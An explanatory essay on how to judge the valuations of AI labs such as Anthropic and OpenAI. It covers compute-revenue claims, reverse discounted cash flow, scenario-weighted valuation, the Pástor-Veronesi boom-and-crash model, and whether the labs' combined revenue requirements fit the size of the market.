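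Revenue can also lead to more compute, because a company with rising sales can afford more chips and needs them to serve its customers. Friar describes revenue as paying for the next round of compute. Part of the match between compute and revenue is therefore automatic. A bakery's flour use follows its bread sales almost exactly, but buying more flour will raise sales only if the bakery has been turning customers away. Friar believes that OpenAI was turning customers away and would have grown faster with more compute. That is plausible, but the table would look much the same if OpenAI had bought enough compute to meet demand.

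Better models may have raised both revenue and computing capacity, because they attract customers and also investors, whose money pays for data centers. Some improvements need little extra compute. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens, when the company changed how the model kept track of its earlier reasoning but left the model itself unchanged.

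Anthropic's figures don't fit well with a one-to-one link between compute and revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was 14.7 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high. In the next quarter, compute costs grew faster than revenue. These figures measure costs rather than gigawatts and include research, but they suggest that revenue per unit of compute can rise or fall a great deal.

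A better test would look at what happens when capacity arrives at a time unrelated to demand, such as when a builder finishes early or late. If the company raises usage limits and revenue jumps soon after a delayed data center opens, compute was probably holding sales back, but if the new chips sit idle, it wasn't. OpenAI raises the right questions, including how quickly new capacity becomes productive and how efficiently the company uses it. It hasn't published the answers for each data center, so outsiders can't run this test.

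Even if adding compute increases OpenAI's revenue, that alone would not justify the spending. If an extra gigawatt brings in $10 billion a year but costs $12 billion, OpenAI's revenue will grow with its compute while its owners lose $2 billion a year on each gigawatt added.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Labs also argue that better models will help them make the next ones faster, so that an early lead grows. In its October filing, Anthropic described AI to investors as "one of the largest opportunities in history," as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. Among the risks in the November amendment, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," as Rijo reported. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules, so the progress that Anthropic hopes will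 strengthen its business could also bring costs or delays.

As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", and the company warns that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for agents that could build and train models themselves. It dates the earlier stages, such as coding agents in 2025 and 2026, but marks this one only "20XX?". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

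AI already does much of the work. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Friar said OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August.

These figures measure effort and output, but shareholders need to know how much faster the models improve. More code does not speed up an experiment that is waiting for chips. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, multiplying research labor by eight while compute stays the same makes progress only about three times as fast. Even that speedup assumes that eight times as much code is worth eight times as much labor.

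Faster research also does not necessarily give the leader more time before others catch up. Suppose a lab gains one level of ability a year without AI help, and AI doubles the pace of any lab that has reached level 10. The leader has just reached level 10, and the follower is at level 9.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | Behind the leader after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Level 10 | Level 12 | Level 14 | |
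| Follower using only its own models | Level 9 | Level 10 | Level 12 | 1 year |
| Follower that rents the leader's model | Level 9 | Level 11 | Level 13 | 6 months |

A follower that uses only its own models falls two levels behind the leader instead of one, which may let the leader charge more. But its delay is still one year, because it gets the same speedup when it reaches the same level. If the follower can rent the leader's model, it speeds up immediately and halves the delay. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, as Anthropic has done with several models in 2026, but would give up the revenue from selling it. The leader's head start would grow if it could keep its methods secret or buy computing power that others could not get.

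Both Friar and Anthropic argue that their lead, or their path to one, can compound, but they can't both end up in front. Suppose four labs each spend $100 competing for a market worth $300 to the winner and nothing to the others. The winner's owners triple their money, but an investor with equal stakes in all four labs loses a quarter of the investment. So the more strongly an executive argues that the leader will take everything, the more evidence investors need that the executive's own lab will be the leader.

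### Amazon's 1997 letter

Companies made similar arguments long before the current spending on AI. In Amazon's 1997 letter to shareholders, its first as a public company, founder Jeff Bezos wrote that if Amazon had to choose between the appearance of its accounts and the present value of future cash flows, "we'll take the cash flows." He expected market leadership to bring higher revenue, higher profit and better returns on capital. He also told shareholders that some bold investments would fail, and that Amazon would drop those that did not earn an acceptable return.

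Amazon did not report a full-year profit until 2003, after about $3 billion of accumulated losses. By the autumn of 2001, its shares had fallen more than 90% from their 1999 peak. Investors who held on eventually did extremely well, so early losses do not prove that a business is bad or that its managers are ignoring shareholders.

But Amazon's success is weak evidence that another company that puts growth before profit will succeed. Webvan, an online grocer, ordered $1 billion of automated warehouses in 1999, before it knew whether it would have enough customers to need them, and went bankrupt in 2001. Pets.com, which Amazon partly owned, closed in November 2000, nine months after going public.

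Suppose 5% of young companies with large losses eventually succeed, and that 90% of those successes and 70% of the failures told shareholders to focus on the long term. An investor who hears this argument from such a company should raise their estimate of its chance of success from 5% to only about 6%. The argument would be better evidence if failing companies rarely used it.

The letter did contain some evidence that a weak company would find harder to offer. Repeat customers placed more than 58% of Amazon's orders in the last quarter of 1997, up from more than 46% a year earlier. Amazon also collected money from its customers before it had to pay its suppliers, so growth brought in some of the cash it needed. The ninefold growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is similar evidence, though neither company's figures guarantee success.

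Amazon also needed good timing. It sold about $670 million of convertible bonds in February 2000, a month before technology shares began to collapse, and might have run short of cash if it had waited. OpenAI will need far more patience from investors, because it expects to use up $278 billion of cash by 2030, more than 90 times Amazon's accumulated losses.

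## Working back from a share price to the profits it requires

Investors can start from a company's market value, work out how much cash the company would have to produce to justify it, and then judge whether that amount is plausible. They can do this without first deciding whether to believe an executive's forecast.

### Discounted cash flow in both directions

A discounted cash flow valuation adds up the present value of all the free cash flow a company will ever produce. If F₁ is the free cash flow in the first year, F₂ in the second, and so on, the company is worth

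V = F₁ / (1 + r) + F₂ / (1 + r)² + F₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

Nobody can forecast every year separately, so analysts do it up to some year T and then assume that the cash grows at a constant rate g. The value, in year T, of all the cash that comes later is called the terminal value:

Terminal value = F_T × (1 + g) / (r − g)

At a 12% discount rate and 3% growth, $100 of free cash flow in year T gives a terminal value of $1,144. The growth rate has to be lower than the discount rate, or the terminal value would be infinite. It also can't stay above the economy's growth rate, because the company would eventually become larger than the economy.

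Terminal value matters most for companies that will spend their cash on growth for years. In the simplest case, the company pays out nothing before year T and needs no new money either. Its value today is then the terminal value discounted by T years, and solving for the cash flow gives a reverse discounted cash flow:

F_T = V × (1 + r)^T × (r − g) / (1 + g)

An investor who pays $100 and wants 12% a year needs the investment to be worth $157 after four years. To be worth that much, the company needs $13.75 of free cash flow in the fourth year, growing 3% a year after that.

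### PitchBook's calculation at $965 billion

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. In a June note, PitchBook calculated that this price required $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, assuming a 12% discount rate and 3% growth after 2030. Under those assumptions, the required amount is $133 billion if only cash flows after 2030 are counted and $122 billion if the 2030 cash flow is included, so PitchBook's range covers both.

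PitchBook assumed that a mature Anthropic would turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow, a share called the cash margin. At that margin, the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. Its revenue would have to grow from about $50 billion by 62% to 73% a year for four years, which PitchBook says no software company has done at this size.

PitchBook also valued Anthropic under three scenarios:

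| Scenario | Gross margin | Cash margin | 2030 revenue | 2030 free cash flow | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | 15–20% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for $965 billion | 40–50% | 30–35% | $345–450 billion | $120–135 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion |

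Each value is about 7.3 times 2030 free cash flow. The bull case has two to three times the bear case's revenue but is worth about six times as much, because its cash margin is also more than twice as high. Even the highest value in the base case is 9% below the price investors had just paid.

Anthropic has since published some of the figures PitchBook was waiting for. PitchBook estimated the gross margin by subtracting all compute costs from revenue, and expected 44% in the second quarter. By that measure, Anthropic's margin was 52% in the second quarter and fell to 42% in the third. PitchBook had called the third quarter the real test because Anthropic would start paying full price for its SpaceX capacity.

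The true gross margin is higher, since compute costs include research. But research also uses cash, so the higher margin helps the valuation less than it might seem. Anthropic's operations brought in cash equal to about 16% of revenue in the third quarter, including interest on money from investors. This is close to the cash margin in the bear case, although a company growing this fast may well become more profitable as it matures.

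### The price of the public offering

Anthropic's $83 offering price was above its planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). On PitchBook's assumptions, and again allowing four years, that price requires about $206 billion of free cash flow in 2030. At the same cash margins, revenue would need to be roughly $590 billion to $690 billion. At a 10% discount rate, the required free cash flow falls to about $149 billion and the required revenue to $425 billion to $500 billion.

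These illustrations of what the price requires are not forecasts, but they can be compared with one. A Reuters report carried by Euronext in August said the valuation depended on forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. To reach $590 billion or more by 2030 from there, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow at least 74% in both 2029 and 2030. At the 10% discount rate, it would have to grow at least 48% in both years.

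The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, especially those about what happens after 2030. The table changes one at a time:

| Assumption | Free cash flow needed in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 12% discount rate, 3% growth after 2030 | $206 billion |
| 10% discount rate | $149 billion |
| 12.54% discount rate | $223 billion |
| 3.5% growth after 2030 | $194 billion |
| 20% growth for five years after 2030, then 3% | $106 billion |
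| Investors in 2030 pay 25 times free cash flow | $94 billion |
| Free cash flow stops after 2040 | $364 billion |

Ludovic Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies, is skeptical of such exercises. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he suggests that the choice between 3% and 3.5% permanent growth probably determines whether an analyst arrives at $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion. In this section's calculation, that choice changes the required cash by only 6%. But Phalippou is right that "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics," since other reasonable-looking choices cut the answer in half.

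One of those choices is when fast growth ends. PitchBook assumes 2030 and calls this conservative. With a 12% discount rate and 3% growth afterward, the terminal value is only 11.4 times that year's free cash flow. Investors often pay much more for large companies. Finshots' *Is Anthropic overvalued?* estimates that a $2 trillion Anthropic would need yearly profit of $59 billion to $79 billion to match stock indexes, which trade at 25 to 34 times earnings. If investors in 2030 paid 25 times Anthropic's free cash flow, $94 billion would be enough. Buyers who rely on that multiple are betting that other investors will still be optimistic in four years.

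A competitor could also end Anthropic's advantage. In the 12% case, about 43% of the terminal value comes from cash that arrives after 2040. *Chasing New Frontiers* (Khan, 2026), a report for the research firm Morningstar, forecasts that Anthropic's research skills and cost advantages will let it earn more on its capital than investors require for the next ten years, until 2036. The case where cash stops after 2040 is extreme, because a company that loses its advantage usually keeps earning something, but the first row of the table assumes that cash keeps growing forever.

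The discount rate can change without any news from Anthropic. In September 2026, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.75% to 5.29%, according to *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows* (Damodaran, 2026). If Anthropic's investors raised their required return by the same 0.54 percentage points, the company would need $17 billion more free cash flow in 2030 to justify the same price.

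An investor can also choose a forecast and solve for the yearly return. Cape Fear Advisors did this for Anthropic in October, using a price of $2 trillion. It assumed either a weak or a strong first year, followed by revenue growth at the pace of Alphabet's best ten years. If first-year revenue were about $82 billion, a buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over a decade, less than on a government bond. If it were $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Buying at $1.5 trillion would add about three percentage points a year if the company ended up with the same value. In the weak case, a buyer at the offering price could therefore roughly match or slightly beat the return on a government bond, but with far more risk.

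### New shares and new cash

The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted value, so it includes shares that employees and others have the right to receive but do not own yet. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that on November 20, at $91.24 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion fully diluted but only $1.2 trillion on the shares already outstanding. At a 12% discount rate, the fully diluted value requires $234 billion of free cash flow in 2030, and the lower value requires $165 billion. The fully diluted value is the better guide for a long-term investor, because most of the extra shares will probably have a claim on the profits by 2030. At $83 a share, it implies about 18 billion shares, so each extra dollar on the share price requires about $2.5 billion more free cash flow in 2030.

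Anthropic raised more than first reported because the banks that ran the offering used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that it received about $91.6 billion from the offering, before fees, and another $26.0 billion from seven companies that bought shares privately at the same price, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The privately sold shares carry no votes, but they have the same right to profits as ordinary shares, so they count in full.

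Selling shares at a fair price does not by itself make a company more or less overvalued. Anthropic gained $117.6 billion of cash and issued shares worth the same amount. Of the $206 billion of free cash flow it needs in 2030, about $16 billion is the return on this cash, and the other $190 billion has to come from what it already had.

How Anthropic uses the cash matters more. Damodaran (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that the company already had about $114 billion before the offering. If it never needed any of the combined $232 billion, an investor could subtract that cash from the price, and the business would have to produce only $174 billion in 2030. If it spends all the cash on reaching its 2030 revenue, the investor can't subtract any of it, and the required amount stays at $206 billion.

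If Anthropic raised and spent another $200 billion in 2028, the free cash flow it needs would rise to about $228 billion, because the new investors would want a return too. Paying employees in shares would also raise the requirement. If this increased the number of shares by 1% a year, the stake held by today's buyers would be about 4% smaller by 2030, and Anthropic would need about $215 billion of free cash flow to give them the same return.

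### Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic

Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Aswath Damodaran valued the company the usual way, working from a forecast to a price. He assumed revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a discount rate of 9.74%. *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that he arrived at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the company's value at the offering price three weeks later.

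Damodaran had already run the calculation in reverse in August, when Anthropic's rumored price was $2 trillion. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* uses a 10% discount rate and assumes that Anthropic keeps 30% of its revenue as operating profit after tax. The company would need close to $1.2 trillion of annual revenue if the AI market took ten years to mature, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen. The reverse formula gives about the same answers if profits grow 3% a year after the market matures and are all available to investors.

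The two approaches give fairly similar values. With the October revenue, margin and discount rate, the formula gives $1.66 trillion before tax and $1.31 trillion after tax at 21%. Damodaran's $1.48 trillion is higher than the after-tax figure, presumably because it includes some cash from before 2036 or rests on more generous assumptions about later years.

PitchBook's assumptions are stricter than Damodaran's, with a higher discount rate and only four years to reach maturity. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, they require Anthropic to earn $590 billion or more in 2030, while Damodaran considers the same valuation fair if revenue reaches $1 trillion in 2036. An investor can therefore think $83 was a fair price without expecting Anthropic to meet PitchBook's 2030 target.

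金融界 also gives Damodaran's best and worst cases for 2036 revenue, $1.5 trillion and $200 billion. If nothing else changed, a company with $200 billion of revenue would be worth about a fifth of $1.48 trillion, or roughly $300 billion.

### What a multiple of sales leaves out

Investors often compare companies by dividing their market value by their revenue. This is convenient for companies with little or no profit, but the result depends a great deal on which revenue they use. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's multiples were:

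| Measure of revenue | Amount | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 43 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualized | $68 billion | 22 |
| Forecast for 2028 | $195 billion | 8 |

The ratio of valuation to revenue also depends on which sales the company counts. In June, PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue of $47 billion would fall to between $25 billion and $35 billion without the cloud partners' share and the sales to Amazon and Google themselves. The $965 billion valuation would then be 28 to 39 times revenue instead of 20.5 times.

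A multiple of sales also leaves out the profit margin. R&D World calculated that a $2 trillion valuation on $120 billion of annualized revenue, or about 17 times sales, would be about 325 times operating profit at a 5.1% margin but 56 times at a 30% margin. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni built a calculator that makes the margin explicit. It multiplies a forecast of Anthropic's 2028 revenue by a profit margin, and then by the price investors will pay per dollar of profit (Etzioni, 2026, *Is Anthropic worth $2 trillion?*). With $195 billion of revenue, a $1.5 trillion value requires investors to pay 31 times profit at a 25% margin, or 77 times at a 10% margin.

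The reverse calculation shows how growth and margins can stand in for each other. On PitchBook's assumptions, a company's value divided by its current sales is

V / S = 7.3 × G × m

where G is how many times larger its revenue will be in four years, and m is its cash margin at that point. A multiple of 22 is justified if revenue grows about ninefold and the cash margin is 35%. It is also justified if revenue grows fifteenfold and the margin is 20%. These would be very different companies, but they have the same multiple today.

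A company's reinvestment needs are harder to see than its growth or profit margin, but they also affect its value. Consider two companies with $100 of sales, $25 of profit after tax and 20% growth. The first needs $1 of new capital for every $3 of added sales, the ratio Damodaran assumes for Anthropic, and the second needs $1 for every $1. To add $20 of sales, the first company invests about $7 and has $18 left for its owners, while the second invests $20 and has $5 left. The first should therefore have a much higher multiple of sales, even though both companies have the same growth and profit margin.

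Growing from $68 billion to $1 trillion of revenue would take about $310 billion of investment if each dollar invested adds $3 of revenue, and about $930 billion if it adds $1. Damodaran points out that Anthropic's accounts show little investment in computing power so far because most of it is committed for future years, and many of those commitments will be recorded as rent. An investor who applies a mature software company's profit margin to Anthropic's revenue may therefore leave out most of the cost of its growth.

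Comparing companies by their revenue multiples can hide the same differences in margins and capital needs. Euronext put Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet company Cloudflare at 41.6 times. Anthropic's offering price was about 30 times its 2026 revenue, which will be about $50 billion if fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's. That lower multiple is little evidence that Anthropic is cheaper unless the companies' margins and capital needs are also compared. Tunguz's *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months* found a similar gap in May, when Anthropic was growing nearly three times as fast as Palantir, and attributed it partly to Anthropic's need for capital and its uncertain profitability. The companies with high multiples may also be overpriced, in which case a company valued by comparison with them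 will be overpriced too.

### What the whole industry has to earn

The same method works for an industry. In November 2025, JPMorgan analysts expected AI investment of roughly $5 trillion through 2030 and estimated that earning a 10% return on it would require about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely. A 10% return on that investment is $500 billion a year, so $650 billion of revenue would be enough only if running costs and replacement chips took less than a quarter of it.

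Replacing chips is expensive. If $80 of every $100 spent on a data center goes on equipment that lasts five years, and $20 on buildings that last twenty, the owner needs about $23 a year after running costs to earn 10%, compared with $10 if nothing wore out. The four hyperscalers planned to spend roughly $740 billion in 2026, some of it unrelated to AI. At the same rate, they would need about $174 billion a year after running costs. If running costs took a quarter of revenue, the 2026 purchases would need to bring in revenue of about $231 billion a year for five years.

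In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran starts from market prices and values all companies that sell AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he calls probably conservative. Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion would make up more than half of that. With a 20% margin, the whole group would need $5 trillion of revenue a year if investors waited ten years, and more than $8 trillion if they waited fifteen. With a 10% discount rate and 3% growth afterward, the reverse formula gives somewhat lower figures of $4.4 trillion and $7.1 trillion.

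Damodaran's figure is nearly eight times JPMorgan's, but he was estimating what would justify the prices of the companies that use the data centers, while JPMorgan was estimating what would repay the cost of the data centers themselves. In Damodaran's calculation, investors also have to wait ten years, by which time $5 trillion must have grown to about $13 trillion. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together will probably have about $86 billion of revenue in 2026, and the industry's total will be higher because other companies sell AI products too.

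An industry estimate should count each customer's dollar only once. Suppose a customer pays a lab $100, the lab pays a cloud company $50 for computing power, and $20 of that pays for chips:

| | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $100 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Cloud company | $50 | $20 | $15 | $15 |
| Chip supplier | $20 | $0 | $8 | $12 |
| **Total** | **$170** | **$70** | **$48** | **$52** |

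The three companies report a combined $170 of revenue, but customers paid only $100, which covers $48 of outside costs and $52 of profit. The companies' profits can be added together, but adding their revenues counts some of the same money more than once. For example, an analyst who added the revenue Anthropic needs to the revenue Google Cloud needs would count Anthropic's payments to Google twice. Market values can overlap as well, since Amazon's share price already includes the value of its stake in Anthropic.

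In *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, Damodaran (2026) separates the companies that build data centers, their suppliers and the companies that sell AI products, and argues that their interests are starting to diverge. In the table, if the cloud company cut its price by $10, the lab's profit would rise to $35 and the cloud company's would fall to $5. The industry would still earn $52, so investors who owned all three companies in proportion to their size would be no better or worse off, but those who owned only the cloud company would lose two-thirds of their profit.

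## Valuing a company when the size of its market is unknown

Damodaran's best case for Anthropic's 2036 revenue is $1.5 trillion, and his worst is $200 billion. The gap is wide partly because nobody knows how much customers will eventually spend on AI. They might buy it the way they buy software today, or use it in place of much of their staff. A single forecast in the middle would describe neither case well, so an investor can value the company in each case and average the results.

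### Averaging across outcomes

If outcome 1 has probability p₁ and would make the company worth V₁ today, outcome 2 has probability p₂ and would make it worth V₂, and so on, then the company is worth

V = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃ + …

The probabilities have to add up to 100%, and each V is a present value. For an imaginary lab, the calculation might look like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Value today | Contribution |
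|---|---|---|---|
| The lab fails | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| It becomes one of many suppliers | 40% | $0.3 trillion | $0.12 trillion |
| It leads a large software market | 15% | $2 trillion | $0.30 trillion |
| AI does much of the world's paid work, and the lab leads | 5% | $20 trillion | $1.00 trillion |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **$1.42 trillion** |

The least likely outcome accounts for 70% of the lab's value. A buyer who pays $1.42 trillion for the whole lab has an 80% chance of losing at least 79% of the money, but the price is fair if the probabilities are right.

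The valuation is very sensitive to the probability of the last outcome. Moving one percentage point from that outcome to failure lowers the value by $200 billion, or 14%. An investor who puts the last outcome at 3% values the lab at $1.02 trillion, and one who puts it at 8% values it at $2.02 trillion. Nothing like this has happened before, so there is no track record to settle their disagreement.

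Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of venture capital, thinks investors in OpenAI reason in roughly this way. IEEE ComSoc's *FT: Scale of AI private company valuations dwarfs dot-com boom* relays his summary of their logic, that artificial general intelligence would make it "all worth it" and anything less would not. His summary leaves out two probabilities. The 5% in the table could be a 20% chance that AI becomes that capable, multiplied by a 25% chance that this lab is the one that profits.

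In June, PitchBook gave valuation ranges for its bear, base and bull cases but no probabilities. Their midpoints are about $235 billion, $713 billion and $1.4 trillion. If the base case had a 50% chance, the $965 billion valuation at which private investors bought in May was fair only if the bull case had a 42% chance and the bear case 8%. The public offering's $1.5 trillion valuation is above all three midpoints, so no set of probabilities can produce it. Buyers at that price must have used a discount rate below PitchBook's 12% or expected the company to do better than the middle of the bull case.

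An investor who lists failure as a possible outcome should not also raise the discount rate to allow for it, because that counts the same risk twice. If the table already gives failure a 40% chance, raising the rate from 10% to 15% for the same risk cuts the present value of cash that arrives in ten years by a further 36%.

### How uncertainty about growth raises value

Suppose a company will grow at either 10% or 30% a year for ten years, with equal chances. With continuous compounding, it ends up either 2.7 or 20.1 times its present size, for an average of 11.4. A company certain to grow at 20% ends up only 7.4 times its present size. The average growth rate is the same, but the uncertain company has a larger expected size because, with compounding, the extra growth in the good case adds more to the final size than the slower growth in the bad case subtracts.

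Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi pointed out in 2003 that this can make a company with uncertain prospects more valuable. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, build on that result. If the growth rate follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the company's expected size after T years, as a multiple of its size today, is

exp(mT + s²T²/2)

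With m at 20%, s at 10% and T at ten years, uncertainty raises the company's expected size from 7.4 to 12.2 times its present size. The median is still 7.4 times, and there is a 69% chance that the company ends up smaller than the expected size.

The formula applies to uncertainty about the average growth rate over the whole period. Year-to-year variation matters much less because good and bad years partly cancel out. If the average were certain to be 20% and each year's growth varied around it independently, with the same 10% standard deviation, the expected size would be only 7.8.

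The effect grows very quickly with time, as the expected sizes at a mean growth rate of 20% show:

| Standard deviation of growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 8.4 | 90 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 12.2 | 403 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 54.6 | about 163,000 |

The figures in the last column are unrealistic. If Anthropic grew 403-fold from its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, its annual revenue would be about $27 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's current output. Very fast growth has to end, and the faster a company grows, the sooner it ends. If the company in the ten-year example can't grow beyond 20 times its present size, its expected size falls from 12.2 to 9.3 times what it is today, and uncertainty adds 1.9 instead of 4.8.

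Competition weakens the effect further. The formula describes size, but shareholders care about profit, and a market that turns out to be very large will attract more competitors than a small one. If margins are lowest when revenue is highest, those high-revenue cases are worth less than the formula suggests.

The result also requires that investors can diversify the risk away. A drug company might be worth $200 if its trial succeeds and nothing if it fails, with equal chances. An investor who owns small stakes in a hundred such companies, each with its own drug, can count on getting close to $100 per company. Other companies might each be worth $200 if the economy booms and nothing if it slumps. Owning a hundred of these is no safer than owning one, and they pay out when investors are already rich. Investors will therefore pay less for them, even though the average payout is the same.

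### Why prices may rise and then fall

This difference is central to Pástor and Veronesi's explanation of booms and crashes in technology shares. In their model, a few small companies try out a new technology while other companies wait to see how well it works. At first, the technology probably won't spread, so its risk is like that of the drug trial, and uncertainty makes the shares more valuable. If wide adoption is ruled out, uncertainty alone makes the shares worth about 73% more at the starting values used in their simulations.

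If the technology does well, investors expect more profit from it and the share price rises. But good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth would then depend on how productive it turns out to be, and investors couldn't reduce that risk by diversifying. They therefore require a higher return, which lowers the price. Expected profits affect the price more at first, but the higher required return later outweighs them.

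Once the economy adopts the technology, the model multiplies the uncertainty term by 1 − 2γ, where γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. At γ = 4, the value in Pástor and Veronesi's simulations, uncertainty that added 5% to a share price before adoption would reduce it by about 29% afterward.

The economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of 50,000 simulated histories. In those cases, the new companies' average ratio of market value to book value fell by 2.9 from its peak over about five years. The investors in the model make no mistakes and never expect prices to fall. The pattern appears partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded, while investors at the time did not know which ones would.

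The internet boom fits the model well. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq index, which included many internet companies, became three times as volatile and twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market. Share prices reached their low in 2002, and US productivity growth sped up afterward. Railroad shares also fell more than others before and during 1857, around the time Pástor and Veronesi think it became clear that railroads would spread across the country. The model shows that a crash doesn't prove investors were foolish. But two episodes are not many, and overexcited investors would have produced a similar rise and fall in prices, so the model's fit doesn't show that investors were sensible.

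AI's risk is probably no longer easy to diversify. According to *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, seven large technology companies were worth $23.7 trillion in August 2026, and AI investment accounted for about 1 percentage point of the US economy's 2.5% growth in 2024 and 2025. Most people who own a broad index fund would lose money if AI disappointed. An investor who adds a large premium for uncertainty to a lab's value is therefore relying on a result that fits a smaller industry better.

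### When forecasts add up to more than the market

Each company's forecast can be possible even when the forecasts can't all come true. Suppose customers will spend $1 trillion a year on some product in 2036, and three companies have share prices that each require $500 billion of that revenue. Any one of them could win half the market, but together they need one and a half times as much as customers will spend. If value is proportional to revenue, the result might be:

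| Company | Revenue its price requires | Revenue it gets | Value compared with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 billion | $700 billion | 40% higher |
| B | $500 billion | $200 billion | 60% lower |
| C | $500 billion | $100 billion | 80% lower |
| **Total** | **$1,500 billion** | **$1,000 billion** | **33% lower** |

Company A was underpriced, and its shareholders can fairly say the optimists were right, but an investor who bought all three companies still lost a third of the money.

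Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, argue that investors repeatedly overvalue companies pursuing a big market as a group, because such markets attract founders who are overconfident about their products and venture capitalists who are overconfident about picking winners. Damodaran (2019), in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, adds that investors often judge young companies by their number of users or their revenue, so nobody has to state the market share each company would need or check whether those shares add up to more than the whole market. In October 2018, the ten largest listed cannabis companies were worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue. Cannabis shares lost more than half their value within about a year, although the business had changed little.

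The same mistake can occur with probabilities. If investors give each of four labs a 5% chance of leading a world in which AI does much of the paid work, and only one lab can lead, they are assuming that such a world has at least a 20% chance of arriving. An investor who thinks the chance is 10% should conclude that the four labs are overpriced as a group, even without knowing which one will lead.

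Damodaran's best-documented example is online advertising. In August 2015, he calculated the 2025 revenue that each listed company in the business would need to justify its share price. Facebook needed about $129 billion, and the companies together needed $523 billion. Even on optimistic assumptions, he expected the online advertising market to reach $466 billion by then, so he concluded that the companies were overpriced as a group.

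That forecast was too low. Google, Meta and Amazon alone sold about $480 billion of advertising in 2024, a year before the forecast's target date, according to their annual reports. Meta, Facebook's parent company, passed $129 billion of revenue in 2023. Some smaller companies disappointed their investors, but the group's total was achievable. Adding up forecasts is a good test only if the estimate of the market's size is accurate, and estimates based on current spending can miss how much a new product will expand the market.

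Damodaran's August calculation for Anthropic can be applied to three AI labs. With a ten-year wait, each $1 of market value required about $0.60 of yearly revenue.

| Lab | Valuation | Yearly revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its offering price | $1.5 trillion | $900 billion |
| OpenAI, in its latest fundraising | $1.25 trillion | $750 billion |
| xAI, by PitchBook's June figure | $0.25 trillion | $150 billion |
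| **Total** | **$3.0 trillion** | **$1.8 trillion** |

The total leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese labs. It also applies the profit margin Damodaran assumed for Anthropic to all three labs. Using a lower margin, he estimated his own total for all companies that sell AI products at $5 trillion a year.

In an interview that excessreturnspod (2026) published, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that AI had brought in $110 billion over twelve months, and was bringing in $175 billion a year at June's pace. Revenue would have to grow 26% a year to rise from $175 billion to $1.8 trillion in ten years, and 40% a year to reach $5 trillion. Both rates are much slower than the current one, since Azhar's two figures suggest that revenue has been roughly tripling each year. But ten years is a long time to keep growing at 40%, and we can't tell from the growth rate alone whether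 customers have $5 trillion to spend.

### Three ways to measure the market

Analysts can compare the revenue that AI companies need with what the world spends on software, with what it pays workers, or with everything it produces. Round figures are enough for this comparison:

| Measure | Rough size per year | Share needed for $1.8 trillion | Share needed for $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software spending | $1.5 trillion | 120% | 333% |
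| Pay for all work | $60 trillion | 3% | 8% |
| World output | $120 trillion | 1.5% | 4% |

Whether the three labs' share prices look impossible or modest depends largely on which market is used to judge them. To justify those prices, the labs would need more than all the money that companies and governments now spend on software if AI is just another kind of software, but only 3% of what the world pays its workers if AI replaces labor.

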